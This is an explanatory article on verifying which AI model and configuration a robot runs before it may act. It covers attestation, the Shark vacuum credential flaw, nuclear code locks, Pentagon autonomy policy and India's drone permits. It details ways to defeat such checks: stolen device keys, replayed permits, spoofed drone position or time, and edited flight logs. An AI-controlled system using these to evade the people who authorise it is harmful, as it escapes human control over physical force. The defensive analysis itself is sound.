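# Attestation and identity for AI-controlled robots: verifying which model and configuration may act

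## What a robot must prove before it may act

Robot attestation is a set of techniques for establishing, before a robot moves, which machine it is, what software and settings it is running, and whether someone with the right to do so has permitted the movement. Computer security engineers developed these techniques for laptops, phones and servers. Robots run by AI models need them because an operator can change what the robot does by replacing one file, without changing how the robot looks.

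A warehouse owner might lease a crate-lifting robot arm from one company and its control model from another, while a third company runs the system that schedules its jobs. The control model is the neural network that turns camera images and instructions into motion. It runs within a configuration made up of the firmware, prompts, gripper settings, and speed and force limits. Before the arm swings a crate past a worker, the owner needs to verify that it is the leased arm and not another machine on the network using its name, that it is running the model and limits the owner's safety engineer approved, and that someone with the authority to do so permitted this lift at this force. A serial number can't verify any of this because any device can transmit one, and a version field is inadequate because it contains whatever the software writes there.

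### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-384, one of the hash functions on the US list for national security systems (Stern, 2026), turns any input into 384 bits, whether it is a one-line settings file or a control model of many gigabytes. Changing a single number in the model produces a fingerprint with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. The owner can therefore store a file's 48-byte hash and compare later hashes with it instead of comparing whole files. But a hash contains no secret, so anyone who has seen the right value can send it. A correct hash arriving over the network is therefore not evidence of what the arm is running.

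A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The signer uses that key to compute s = Sign(private key, m) for a message m. Anyone with the mathematically related public key can then compute Verify(public key, m, s), which returns yes or no. If even one character of m is changed, Verify returns no, and the public key doesn't help anyone produce a new valid s.

A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its owner. A certificate is a short document, signed by an authority such as the arm's manufacturer, that links a public key to a particular device. The checker stores the authority's public key in advance and uses it to verify the certificate. Certificates don't need to be secret, because a copied one is useless without the matching private key.

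A signature made yesterday still verifies today, so an attacker could record the arm's healthy report, tamper with the arm, and replay the recording. To prevent this, the owner sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and accepts only a signature that covers it. The arm must therefore return one signature over the hash of the model, the hash of the configuration and the nonce, plus a certificate linking the signing key to that arm.

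All of this depends on mathematics that may weaken within a robot's working life. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged owners of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today. Stern's list also includes two firmware signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, whose security depends on hash functions instead of the lattice mathematics that the attack targets. A buyer of robot arms would do well to ask which scheme the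 boot chip uses, since it may be impossible to change later.

### Identity installed at the factory

A device identity is a name backed by a private key that only one machine should hold. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes two ways to give a machine that key. The factory can generate the key on its own equipment and copy it into the robot, but then the key exists in readable form outside the robot, and its secrecy may depend on little more than the factory's physical security. Alternatively, a chip in the robot can generate the key pair, so that the private key never leaves the chip. The factory must then make sure that the public key it certifies came from that chip, because an attacker who substitutes their own key would get a genuine certificate for a fake robot.

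Many computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that uses its keys for a few operations and does not release them. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) explains what these keys do. The manufacturer installs an endorsement key and a certificate for it. This key can decrypt messages but cannot sign them. To confirm that the chip is real, the checker encrypts a secret with the key's public half, and only the genuine chip can recover it. The same exchange confirms that an attestation key belongs to the chip. The attestation key signs only reports of the chip's own measurements; if it could sign arbitrary text, malicious software could have the chip sign a forged report. Another key identifies the machine on the network in everyday use. Because that key can sign anything, administrators often lock it so that it works only after the machine has started in an approved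 state.

The chip is the arm's root of trust, meaning that everything else depends on it working correctly. Nothing in the arm measures the chip, so the checker relies on the manufacturer's assurance that it can be trusted. Researchers have extracted keys from hardware of this kind.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A robot arm with an unforgeable identity can still run any software. Secure boot limits what can start at power-on. Code in read-only memory checks the bootloader's signature, the bootloader checks the operating system's signature, and a stage that fails its check does not start. But secure boot will start anything with a valid signature, including a driver that its maker signed without noticing it contained malicious code.

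Measured boot, which a machine can use alongside secure boot, follows the same sequence but blocks nothing. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and sends this measurement to the security chip, which adds it to a running record that later software cannot reverse. As Wisehart summarizes it, secure boot relies on signed artifacts and measured boot on signed measurements. Measured boot can expose the malicious driver with the valid signature, because the driver's hash is missing from the approved list.

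In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, read-only code measures a bootloader and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, which could then measure an application. The warehouse arm's control model comes one step later, as a data file that the application loads once everything else is running. Measured boot covers the model only if some code hashes that file before loading it. Otherwise, the arm can produce a valid attestation that contains nothing about the model.

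Measured boot also needs ongoing maintenance. Every firmware update changes the hashes, so a healthy machine fails the check unless someone with authority has already approved the new values. Wisehart calls measuring each boot step on every machine in an organisation a tremendous undertaking, and relies on other monitoring software to handle attacks after a machine has started.

### One attestation, from challenge to permission

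The document by Birkholz and colleagues, better known as RFC 9334, supplies the vocabulary for the rest of the process. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical specifications, published it as an informational document, outside its formal standards track. It defines roles and no message format, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to talk to each other. The attester is the device under examination. The verifier checks the attester's signed report against approved values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to permit something. (RFC 9334 calls the signed report "Evidence"; here it is the attestation.)

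One of its use cases, which is close to robotics, covers potentially harmful physical equipment such as power grids, traffic control and hazardous chemical processing. The organisation in charge must ensure that only authorised code and users can control the process. The attester is the device or application requesting control. The relying party is the device connected to the dangerous machinery, and it accepts commands only from requesters that satisfy the policy. On the warehouse arm, the attester would be the computer running the control model, and the relying party would be a separate controller that switches power to the motors. Because the controller is separate, it could still reject commands if someone tampered with the model's computer.

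With a verifier on the owner's server, one exchange runs as follows.

1. The arm's computer requests permission to start a lift.
2. The motor-side controller obtains a nonce from the verifier, passes it to the arm and notes the time.
3. The arm's security chip signs its recorded measurements together with the nonce.
4. The arm sends this attestation to the controller, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
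5. The verifier traces the signing key to the manufacturer's certificate, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares each measurement with the approved values. It returns a result with an expiry time.
6. The controller authenticates the result and applies the owner's own rules: whether this arm belongs in this part of the warehouse, whether the job is on the schedule, whether the force is within the limit.
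7. If everything passes, the controller powers the motors.

Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after the way an employer contacts a job applicant's former employer directly. In their passport model, the arm instead obtains the verifier's result once and presents it to several relying parties. This reduces traffic and tolerates a temporary loss of connection, but the result is older each time the arm reuses it. In both models, the relying party assumes by default that the device is not compliant, so the arm stays still if a check fails or is missing. Staying still is safe for a warehouse arm but may not be for a drone in flight.

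Timing needs its own rule. The controller acts only if

time(operation) − time(nonce relayed) < threshold.

If the threshold is ten seconds, the robot can start a lift four seconds after step 2, but it needs a new exchange if a jammed conveyor delays the lift to twelve seconds. A shorter threshold narrows the time-of-check gap, the interval between checking a device and its acting, but requires more exchanges. It cannot eliminate the gap because, according to the RFC, the device's state might change immediately after it generates the report.

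A less obvious gap lies on the other side of the signature. The nonce proves that the chip signed recently, but the chip may have recorded the measurements when the arm last started, three weeks ago. RFC 9334 therefore allows a second test, which adds the age of the measurement to the time since the verifier sent the nonce:

[time(result) − time(nonce sent)] + [time(signed) − time(measured)] < threshold.

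With a threshold of one day, the three-week-old measurement fails even if the signature is new. The test works only if the verifier can rely on the arm to report the second interval correctly.

### A genuine identity with too many rights

Step 6 is easy to leave out because the cryptographic checks have already succeeded by then. Birkholz and colleagues warn against omitting it, using the example of a company that checks laptops before admitting them to its network. The company wants to admit only healthy laptops that it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

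A system that treats a valid identity as sufficient can let one robot's credentials control another, as happened with Shark's robot vacuums. On 13 July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 published *No Shark is Safe*. *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that he connected to exposed pins on one vacuum's circuit board, found a boot console with no password, and reached the machine's private key and certificate, which were stored as ordinary files. The certificate was genuine and unique to that vacuum. Shark's cloud service, which ran on Amazon Web Services, checked it correctly and then let its holder read and write messages for any Shark vacuum in the same Amazon region. One field in those messages carried commands that the receiving vacuum ran with full privileges. tokay0 used the first vacuum's credentials to take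 control of a second one, a different model that he had also bought, and watched its camera feed as it drove around.

Over 24 hours in one region, he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply that he took as confirmation of the command feature. He did not test or enter any of them. The second vacuum's own certificate was correctly restricted, but that did not protect it because the first vacuum had the excessive rights.

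A security tester quoted in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The cloud service established who was connecting but did not limit what that device could reach. A hardware-protected key would have been harder to steal but would not have fixed the flaw, because an attacker who controlled one vacuum could have had its chip sign for them, and the cloud service would still have accepted commands for other people's machines. The remedy was a server-side rule restricting each certificate to its own device. tokay0 first contacted SharkNinja, the manufacturer, on 1 March, and the company patched the flaw on 20 July. In February, a similar authorisation flaw had exposed about 6,700 DJI Romo vacuums, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*.

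### Permission at a stated force

An authorisation token is a signed, time-limited permit stating which device may do what, where and within which limits. For the warehouse arm, it might specify the arm's public key, one loading bay, the next twenty minutes and a maximum force.

Force level can mean a physical maximum, in units such as newtons of push or metres per second of speed, or a class of action, such as warning, less-lethal or lethal. The second sense is the one that matters for armed or police robots. A safety controller, the separate certified computer that enforces limits whatever the main software requests, can compare a sensor reading with a limit of 80 newtons many times a second. But no sensor can directly measure whether an action is less-lethal, because that depends on the tool, the distance and the person in front of the robot. Somebody therefore has to translate the class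 into conditions a machine can check, such as which payload the robot may release. Even the physical limit depends on configuration, since 80 newtons does very different harm through a blade than through a padded gripper.

### Six threats

The table sets out the threats against which to judge each of the cases that follow, as they would appear on the warehouse arm.

| Threat | On the warehouse arm | Main defence |
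|---|---|---|
| Impostor device | A laptop on the network uses the arm's name and collects its permits | A device identity whose key stays in hardware |
| Swapped model | A contractor loads a different control model under the old file name | A measurement of the model file, compared with the approved hash |
| Altered configuration | The model is unchanged, but someone has raised the force limit | Measurements of the settings; limits held in the safety controller |
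| Copied or replayed token | Someone presents yesterday's heavy-lift permit again, or uses it on another arm | Nonces, expiry times, and tokens tied to one device's key |
| Change after the check | The arm passes at 08:00 and an attacker alters the running program at 08:05 | Short-lived permission and repeated checks during operation |
| Approved model, wrong use | The right model on the right arm receives an order to push a pallet into an occupied aisle | Permits limited to a task and place; human review of orders |

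These defences do nothing on a machine that does not require credentials, and many robots require none. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports figures from a vulnerability database that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened in December 2026. Of 255 robot-specific flaws, attackers could exploit 167 over a network without a login or any action by the user. The article also describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. A modified control app could exploit this flaw to join a live session unnoticed alongside the real operator.

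Where these checks exist, cryptography handles some threats better than others. A model file changes rarely enough that someone can approve its hash in advance. Configuration is harder to verify because, although the firmware and the force limit may stay fixed for months, a prompt can change with every job, and nobody can approve the hash of a prompt that hasn't been written yet. Wrong use is harder still to prevent because every signature is valid. The arm is genuine, the model and settings match the approved list, and the token is current, but nobody should have given the order. Only the terms of the permit can exclude such an order, and only if whoever wrote them anticipated the specific hazard, such as an occupied aisle.

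## Codes that unlock weapons

Since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent arming or launching until someone enters the right code. They are the oldest case of a machine that needs authorisation before it can use force. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists whom such a lock should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and America's allies.

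The original reason for the codes was concern about weapons in allied hands. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on fighter-bombers that belonged to other NATO members, and a congressional committee asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of those. Officials also wanted to keep front-line commanders from firing on their own initiative if a stronger conventional force overran them. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* summarizes declassified documents that describe both concerns. Commanders already had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander-in-chief in Europe, but orders could not stop a commander who chose to disobey. A review known as the Partridge report found the safeguards on weapons under US control adequate and, according to OpEdNews, recommended further steps to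 prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to other countries' forces.

In June 1962 the Kennedy administration issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, on permissive links for nuclear weapons in NATO. Declassified papers listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* show that the project grew quickly. A March 1963 memorandum gave it the highest national priority. Another that August dealt with a permissive link for Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force keeps in silos on American soil, so the lock was no longer only a precaution against allies.

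### Where the lock sits

Much of the engineering is secret, but the general arrangement is public. In the abstract of his talk *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin openly offers speculation about how the locks work. A modern nuclear weapon has a barrier around its arming and firing electronics, and a normally open switch keeps the firing circuits disconnected from the detonators until the arming system closes it. These features protect against accidents such as fire and lightning. A permissive action link guards against people by preventing the arming sequence from finishing until someone enters the code.

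The early versions were electromechanical switches with a single four-digit code. On some bombs the crew entered it through a controller in the cockpit. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every five seconds would exhaust them in under fourteen hours. Later versions used longer codes and locked up after a limited number of wrong attempts. If a lock allows k different guesses at a random n-digit code, the thief's chance of success is

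k / 10ⁿ.

If a weapon allows only five guesses at a six-digit code, for example, a thief's chance of unlocking it is one in 200,000, however much time they have. The limit can also lock out a legitimate crew with a garbled code.

Someone with tools and time might also wire around a switch that compares codes. More recent designs encrypt some of the settings the weapon needs to detonate properly. A thief who bypasses the lock still lacks those settings, and anti-tamper systems can wreck the device if someone defeats its other protections. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". A robot maker could similarly encrypt the control model, so that a thief who forced the motors on would still lack a usable model to control them.

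### Unlocking a weapon and believing an order

A code that enables a weapon doesn't show that anyone ordered its use. Minuteman crews authenticate the order separately. When a launch order arrives, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock. If the codes match, the officers have good reason to believe the order is genuine, but they still have to enable the missile and turn two launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

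The crew can't make up the enabling code either. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command provide the codes needed to enable and launch today's Minuteman III. On the warehouse arm, authenticating the order corresponds to checking the signature on a job request, and enabling the missile corresponds to the separate controller powering the motors. If a system merges the two steps, someone who steals the unlocking secret no longer needs a convincing order.

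### Always and never

Nuclear planners want a weapon that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. These aims conflict, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a lock wrongly opens for 1 in 100 unauthorised attempts and wrongly stays shut for 1 in 100 authorised ones. (Real locks are presumably far better.) If a designer puts two of them in series and they fail independently, then

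- the pair wrongly opens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000;
- the pair wrongly stays shut with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50.

The second lock makes unauthorised use a hundred times less likely and doubles the chance that the weapon fails when needed. If either lock alone is enough to release the weapon, unauthorised use is twice as likely as with a single lock, and failure when needed is a hundred times less likely. These figures assume that the locks are independent, which is optimistic, since a thief who finds one code may well find the other in the same safe.

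A code that everyone knows keeps weapons usable when ordered but gives up protection against unauthorised use. Whether the Air Force used such a code for its Minuteman missiles has long been disputed. Bruce Blair, who alleged that it did, served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service. He was a launch officer for ten Minuteman II missiles, with backup responsibility for forty more. Blair (2015) maintained that before 1977 the missiles would not accept a launch command unless crews first set a panel in the launch control centre to 00000000, and that all the crews knew this code.

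The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the Minuteman launch code had once been eight zeros. The military answered that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Maggelet (2019) argued in *US Nuclear Weapons Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* that nobody could have set an eight-digit code, because the Minuteman enabling panel had only six code wheels.

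If Maggelet is right, Blair got a detail wrong, but that wouldn't settle the more important question of whether the code was secret from the people it was meant to restrain. The sentence the Pentagon sent to Congress rules out one eight-digit code, but not another that every crew knew. On the other side, Blair's own service covers only a small part of the 1962 to 1977 period given in the press reports, and the memorandum on a permissive link for Minuteman dates from August 1963. The accounts still conflict. Robot buyers face a more mundane version of the same risk whenever an installer leaves a factory password in place so that the night shift won't be locked out.

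### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, deals with the same trade-off. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The glossary defines this as reducing the risk to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", rather than to the lowest possible level, which would mean never engaging.

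The directive's requirements on tampering are broad. Designers must include "appropriate" anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. Testers must repeatedly check that the weapon can withstand cyberattack. The directive refers to other military standards and instructions for the details. Its own text doesn't require a coded lock, a hash of the control model or an attestation before firing, so a contractor could satisfy that text with a weapon that never proves what software it is running.

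Under the rules on software changes, testers must check that any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing hasn't degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, which are conditions the system can be in, and test each one. Changing how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Defense Department officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

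A person must judge what counts as "substantially", because a hash can't show how much a change matters. Correcting one misspelled label changes the hash as completely as retraining the target-recognition model does. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Every quick correction creates another version to test and approve, so the unit in the field may have to choose between software with a known fault and software that has had less testing.

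### The 2026 revision

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the most recent update. Experts told Breaking Defense that this update added clarifications, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and required a review every year after that. The government had still not released the new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest public one, though a replacement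 may be close.

Two events suggest what could change. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. 谭 reports that in September, at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats succeeded in having several safeguards deleted from the draft text. These included requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for human review of targets identified by AI. Several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions of the 2023 directive.

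The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a military AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on disabling serves the "always" requirement because it rules out a vendor with a remote off switch. The ban on unapproved modification is aimed at swapped models and altered configurations. A contract can forbid a vendor to push a silent update, but to detect one the government would need some way to measure what the weapon is running.

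Pentagon software rules in force since 8 September require project teams to record which AI models and versions they used to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules also require a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. These records document how a team made the software, but not which software a particular drone has loaded.

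### Limits by class of force

Directive 3000.09 covers lethal and non-lethal force and sorts weapons partly by which kind they use. An autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, not people). A device that stalls a vehicle's engine with radio waves might qualify, but a similar device aimed at people would not, because the exemption also depends on the target. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected can also skip the review, as can some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles and engage only materiel.

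Police policies restrict the use of robots for deadly force. In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman by detonating an explosive they had sent in on a bomb-disposal robot. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors approved a policy that would have let police use robots as a deadly force option when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other available option. Only a few senior officers could have authorised it. After a week of protest, the board barred deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Officers could still use robots for work such as inspecting suspected bombs.

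In both the military and the police case, people apply the class limit through written rules, before or during an operation. The machine doesn't check it. A safety controller that limits force, like those for robot arms that work beside people, couldn't check it either, because the same gripper can carry a camera or an explosive by the same handle. A technical version of the San Francisco rule would need payloads that identify themselves to the robot, a robot that won't move while carrying an unidentified payload, and a way to deal with officers taping explosives to the robot's frame.

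### What a valid code leaves open

The comparison with nuclear locks works best for deciding who may release force, and it is weaker when software chooses the target. A Minuteman crew launches a missile at a target other people have already selected, but whoever activates an autonomous weapon does so before its control model has chosen one. If a contractor or an intruder has replaced that model since the last test, a valid code still unlocks the weapon, because a PAL checks only the code.

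Attestation could close part of this gap. The lock would open only if

code is valid AND hash(model) = approved hash AND hash(configuration) = approved hash.

This would stop the replaced model. It would not stop an approved model from mistaking a tractor for a tank, because a matching hash shows only that the deployed weapon is running the version that was tested. Testing is the only way to address such mistakes, and testers can't try every field, season and disguise.

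Even that depends on knowing where the relevant software is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. If part of the chain runs on a server far from the drone, an attestation from the drone alone doesn't cover that part. Humans may also have a smaller role in the decision. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

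A nuclear lock also guards a single release. An armed drone might face dozens of decisions in an hour, too many for someone to send a code each time. Directive 3000.09 suggests a more practical arrangement by requiring an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator for further input. A signed permit can include these terms, which would not fit in a four-digit code.

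## India's digital flight permits for drones

India's No Permission, No Take-off (NPNT) scheme required a civilian drone to check a government-signed file before its motors would start. The file, called a permission artefact, named one drone and one operator and set a time window and an area. The operator requested it on Digital Sky, the online platform of India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), and loaded it onto the drone.

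The warehouse owner wants the checks on the robot arm to work, but a drone's operator may be the person the permit is meant to stop. The operator can keep the drone for weeks, open it up and change its software. In that respect the operator is more like a thief with a stolen weapon, except that a consumer drone is unlikely to wreck itself when someone tampers with it.

### The flight module and its key

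The flight module is the part of the drone that checks permits and signs flight records. It can include the flight controller, the small computer that steadies the drone and drives its motors, and a separate companion computer. Each module needs a device identity. *Flight Module Compliance Levels* (2026), issued by ARAI, which certifies drones, allows the maker to generate the key pair inside the module or to generate it elsewhere and send it over an encrypted channel. The maker then signs the module's public key, using credentials from a certificate authority in India. If the maker later replaces the key, the old key may sign the new one. The drone then doesn't have to return to the factory, but a thief who has copied the old key could use it to sign a key of their own.

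Registration gives each drone a second identity, a unique identification number (UIN). According to *Drone Regulation*, a guide to Indian law (Sarin, Irani and colleagues, 2025), the rules tie this number to the serial numbers of the drone, its flight control module and its remote pilot station. Anyone replacing the module or the station must first enter the new serial number on Digital Sky. An owner who replaces the module without doing this breaks the law, but the drone might still fly as before.

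### What the permit contains

The Quality Council of India (QCI), which has a central role in drone certification, built a web application in 2021 to test whether drones obeyed permits. The application's user guide, *NPNT Test Tool*, shows the fields of a sample permit. The table's last column shows whether any of the tool's pre-flight tests covers each field.

| Field | In the sample permit | Tested before take-off |
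|---|---|---|
| Drone ID | A string that the manufacturer supplies | Yes |
| UIN | A temporary number for the test | Yes |
| Operator ID | A temporary number for the test | Yes |
| Start and end time | Eight hours, from 18 to 19 July 2021 | Yes |
| Area | Four corners, enclosing roughly 95 by 140 metres | Yes |
| Maximum altitude | 200 feet | No |
| Number of take-offs | 10 | No |
| Payload and its weight | "Not specified" | No |
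| Pilot's name, ID and PIN hash | Empty | No |

A signature protects every field from editing. The drone may arm, meaning that its motors may start, only if

A drone may fly under a permit only if the government's key verifies the permit's signature, the permit's drone ID, unique identification number (UIN) and operator ID match those stored in the drone, the current time is within the permit's start and end times, and the drone is inside the permitted area.

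The government key must already be in the drone. The permit file includes a certificate, and a module that trusted any certificate in the file would accept a permit that the operator had signed with their own key. QCI's guide specifies only that its signature test uses a permit with an invalid signature. If the tool makes that permit by corrupting a valid signature, a module with this flaw would still reject it and pass the test.

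The identity checks are weaker than the table suggests. In the test, someone types the UIN and operator ID into the drone by hand, and the drone compares these typed values with the signed ones in the permit. An operator who can retype them could match a permit issued to someone else, unless the drone ID or the module's key prevents this. A permit could rule it out by naming the module's public key and requiring the module to prove that it holds the private key. The guide labels the certificate in the permit as the drone's public key, but none of the tests checks for a mismatch.

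Units are another possible source of error. The permit gives altitude in feet and the flight log gives it in metres, so software that compared the two numbers directly would let a drone with a 200-foot limit climb to 200 metres, more than three times its limit. The guide also specifies permit times in UTC and log times in Indian Standard Time, which is five and a half hours ahead. Without conversion, every log entry from a flight under a three-hour permit would appear to fall outside the permitted time.

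### The arming test

The pre-flight part of the test has seven cases. Six contain a fault: an invalid signature, the wrong drone ID, the wrong UIN, the wrong operator ID, a time outside the window, or a position outside the area. In each, the drone must stay disarmed and report the right error. The drone should arm only in the seventh case, which has a valid permit. The tester loads the permits one at a time and enters the drone's response in a web form.

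A single run doesn't cover all seven cases. The tool supplies six permits for this stage, and only one should arm the drone, which leaves five permits for six kinds of fault. If the tool picks five different faults at random, a drone with one broken check has a one in six chance of never receiving the permit that would expose it. Supplying a seventh permit would easily fix this.

The test cases also don't include a permit with no take-offs left. A drone that ignored the take-off limit would pass, and its operator could reuse a permit for ten take-offs all day. Enforcing the limit takes more than a signature check, because the drone must keep a count that its operator can't reset.

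### Flights that break the rules on purpose

The tester then makes four flights under one valid permit. The drone stays within its limits on two consecutive flights, and on another it crosses the boundary once and comes back. The guide recommends starting the last flight five to ten minutes before the permit expires and staying in the air until after it has expired. After each flight, the tester uploads the log, and the tool checks its signature, times and positions.

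In one sample log, the drone crossed the permitted boundary 98 seconds after take-off. It recorded a breach every second for 15 entries, returned, and landed 92 seconds after the last entry. In another sample log, the drone stayed up past its permitted time and landed 64 seconds after the first entry for overstaying.

These flights test only whether the drone records a violation. The log of the boundary flight must contain a breach entry, so a drone that stopped at the boundary would fail. Yet the regulations in force when QCI wrote its samples also required geo-fencing, which they described as restricting the drone's movement to a defined space. A maker who built a strict geo-fence would have needed a way to switch it off for the test.

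Cutting the motors at the boundary would make the drone fall on whatever was below. In *Augmenting Public Key Infrastructure(PKI) to PX4 source code*, an engineer, patleman, instead made the drone return to its launch point after a time or boundary breach, and tested this in simulation. QCI's pass criteria don't require an automatic return, so the pilot can fly the drone back by hand.

### Logs chained by hash

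Each log contains the permit's ID, a list of events with times and positions, and a link to the previous log. The drone signs the result. According to the format table in QCI's guide, the link is a SHA-256 hash, so that for flight n

link in log n = SHA-256(contents of log n − 1).

Suppose an operator makes five flights and wants to hide the third. Deleting log 3 leaves log 4 with a link that matches nothing. Editing log 3 changes its hash, which breaks the same link, and also invalidates its signature. The operator could still delete log 5, because no later log refers to it yet. That deletion can be detected only when the next flight's log arrives, or if somebody already knows that the flight took place.

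The chain also depends on the drone's private key staying secret. With that key, the operator could rewrite log 3, recompute the links in logs 4 and 5, and sign all three again. The new chain would be consistent, and only an earlier copy of the logs held by someone else would reveal the change.

QCI's own samples show that two programs can easily handle the link differently. In the sample logs, the field for the previous hash holds the previous log's signature instead. The sample error report shows the tool rejecting a log because this field contains a signature, which is much longer than the required 64-character hash. Signatures could also have linked the logs, but the drone and the tool have to use the same method.

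### Level 0 and Level 1

How far the logs can be trusted therefore depends on where the key is kept, and India's scheme has two levels. At Level 0, the minimum, the module signs and encrypts in ordinary software on the drone's main system, and the maker has to protect the key from users and other programs. ARAI says only that there should be no mechanism to "easily obtain" the key. The Shark vacuum also kept its key in ordinary software. At Level 1, signing and encryption take place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the main system, and neither the system's programs nor its users can obtain the key or insert false logs.

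patleman tried to add the scheme to PX4, an open-source flight control program, on a Pixhawk, a widely used flight controller. The Pixhawk had no TEE or other secure hardware to isolate the key, so Level 0 was the best it could reach. Even that was hard. The board had about 256 KB of memory, most of it already in use, and it stopped responding when it ran out of working memory during the cryptography. Its operating system also had no random-number source configured, and without one it could not generate a key.

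The developer solved the memory problem by moving the heavy computation to before the flight software starts. The account lists this work as checking permits, generating keys and signing logs. If log signing did move, as the account suggests, a flight's log stays unsigned until the drone next powers up. In that case, an operator could remove the memory card after landing and edit the log before the drone signs it.

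An earlier version ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer carried alongside the flight controller. Moving the work to the Pixhawk saved power and lengthened flights. By contrast, a maker aiming for Level 1 would need extra secure hardware, which adds cost and possibly weight. That hardware would make the key much harder to copy, although researchers have extracted keys from some TEEs.

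Certification bodies still use the two levels. In May 2026, ARAI reissued nearly the same text that Mantri (2023) wrote for the testing company SGS in *Flight Module Compliance Levels*. Both documents open with a purpose beyond permits and logs, which is that nobody should modify a certified drone's firmware or hardware and that there should be automated ways to check that a drone is running what the certifiers approved. Software on the main system does this checking at Level 0, and the TEE does it at Level 1.

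This comes close to attestation, but at Level 0 the checking program runs on the system it checks. Someone who replaces the firmware can also replace the checker with one that reports the old version. ARAI's detailed requirements for Level 1 cover keys, signing and logs, but don't specify which files to measure, when to measure them, or who should receive the result. A maker could put the key in a TEE and leave the decision to arm in ordinary code. An attacker could then delete the line that checks the permit without needing the key.

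### Time, position and firmware

Even an unmodified flight module can approve an illegal flight, because it gets the time and the drone's position from the flight controller. An operator with a permit for a farm could alter the flight controller to report the farm's coordinates while the drone sits beside an airport. The permit's signature would be valid and the reported position would be inside the permitted area, so the module would let the motors start. The operator could also use an expired permit by making the flight controller report an earlier time. The log would record the false time or position, and its entries would still be correctly signed and chained.

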